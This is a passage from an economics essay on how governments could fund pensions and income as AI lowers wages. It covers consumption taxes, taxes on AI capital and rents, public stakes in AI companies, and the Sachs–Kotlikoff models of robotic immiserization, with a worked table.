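Here *s* is the labour share, and *ε* measures how much less people work when a tax reduces their pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 60 per cent. The maximum falls to 18 per cent of GDP when the labour share is 20 per cent, and reaching that 18 per cent would take a tax rate of 91 per cent.

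While people still consume most of what the economy produces, governments could rely mainly on consumption taxes. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy reduces their purchasing power as much as a 20 per cent tax on wages and existing wealth. It does not penalise saving. Somebody with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods today, or invest the money at 5 per cent and buy $84 worth next year, so waiting still earns 5 per cent. A 40 per cent tax on investment income would reduce that return to 3 per cent.

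For the case in the last column of the table, a consumption tax of about 13 per cent could replace the 39 per cent contribution if consumption is two-thirds of GDP. That rate covers an increase in pensions to compensate pensioners, who also pay the tax. People who had saved privately for retirement would get no such compensation, although the tax would reduce what their savings can buy.

Korinek and Lockwood would also tax rents, meaning income above what is needed to get someone to invest. Owners of land, radio spectrum or rare earth deposits earn rents, and so do monopolies. Taxing land rents doesn't reduce the supply of land, but it is often hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that paid off.

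The same reasoning applies to taxes on AI itself. A tax on a household's chatbot subscription is an ordinary consumption tax, but if a drug company uses the chatbot for research, the tax makes that research more expensive. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore exempt business use, as value-added taxes do. They regard taxes on owning robots or computing hardware as a second choice for this stage, since such taxes discourage building more of either.

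Consumption taxes would raise little revenue if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvested nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best tax takes about 4 per cent of the capital each year, which matches a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. Other standard assumptions give 11 per cent, so the exact rate is less reliable than the general principle.

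Governments could also acquire shares in AI companies before wages fall, and either hold them in a sovereign wealth fund or give every citizen a stake. Such shares work like insurance, since they pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it replaces most workers. Imas favours stakes that people cannot sell, because someone who sold theirs in an emergency could end up with neither wages nor capital.

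### Objections to taxing capital

Owners can move their capital abroad. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, expects them to do so if a government threatens to confiscate it, especially if a few people own most of the code. Korinek and Lockwood's model has only one economy, so it leaves out this possibility. The problem is greatest for a tax on computing hardware in a single country, and smaller for taxes on land, which cannot move, or on what residents buy. A country such as Portugal could tax its residents' spending on American AI services much more easily than the profits an American company makes from them.

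Taxes on capital can also reduce investment. Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model, a government could replace a tax on investment income with a consumption tax and leave nobody worse off. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, replies that most countries tax dividends and profits anyway, and that doing so helps people accept the economic system as legitimate. Weinzierl also thinks lost investment would be a minor concern in a world of abundance. That may be right once machines do everything, but it is a serious concern during the transition, because in the task model workers' pay depends on whether investment keeps up with automation.

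Weinzierl has a more basic doubt about whether AI that humans no longer control would let anyone tax its owners. Thompson and colleagues had a similar worry about human owners with overwhelming political power. Both worries are reasons to set up public stakes early, while governments still can, though a later government could take them away.

A government with enough revenue would still have to decide who receives it. If most adults had no job, a state pension would be a basic income with a minimum age. Korinek and Lockwood see little reason to require work in return for support unless work has benefits that people themselves overlook. Weinzierl expects a large basic income to do too little for displaced workers and would rather subsidise work that people find meaningful.

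### How falling wages can reduce saving

Private saving is the usual alternative to a pay-as-you-go pension, but people need an income before they can save. In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs showed how better technology could make later generations poorer. In their model, programmers write code. When code starts to last longer, demand for programmers is high at first. But the code accumulates, and new programmers eventually have to compete with software written by earlier ones. Wages fall, young people save less, and the economy ends up with less capital.

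Imas describes one of their simulations, in which people save relatively little and the share of code that survives into the next generation rises from zero to 70 per cent. National income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting level. Wages end up 25 per cent lower and the capital stock 65 per cent lower. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

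*A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018) presents a simpler model of the same mechanism. In it, everybody works when young, saves part of their wages and lives on those savings in old age. As in Trammell's model, the savings can buy tools, which need workers, or robots, which don't. Suppose people save half of their wages, and each dollar saved comes back as $2 a generation later. Then robots improve, each dollar comes back as $4, and the wage halves as people move their savings from tools to robots.

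| Generation | Wage | Spent when young | Saved | Spent in old age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retires before robots improve | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Retires just as robots improve | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| All later generations | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

One generation gets both the old wages and the new returns. Everyone born later has half as much to spend when young as people had before robots improved, and no more in old age. Total output rises from 200 to 250 when robots improve, then falls to 150 because people have saved less.

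Sachs and colleagues show that a government can prevent this by taxing retired people's capital income and giving the money to the young. In the example, a tax of 50 on each retired generation restores young people's income to 100, so they keep saving 50. They then have 150 to spend in old age after tax, and output stays at 250. Every generation is better off than it was before robots improved.

This transfer is the reverse of a pay-as-you-go pension, which takes money from young workers and gives it to the retired. In such an economy, raising contributions to keep a pension scheme solvent would leave the young with even less to save.

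The model in *Robots Are Us* is a warning about one mechanism but a weak basis for a forecast. Kotlikoff reports that journals kept rejecting the paper as too conjectural. The model assumes that people leave nothing to their children, which Kotlikoff defends by pointing to the debts that older people in rich countries pass on. Imas considers the bad outcome unlikely, partly because each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, which would give governments and pension funds time to react.

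The assumption that retired people spend all their capital is also a poor fit for the likely owners of AI companies, since rich people save a large share of their income. If they own most of the machines, the capital stock may keep growing even as wages fall. Later generations would then live in a richer economy but own very little of it.
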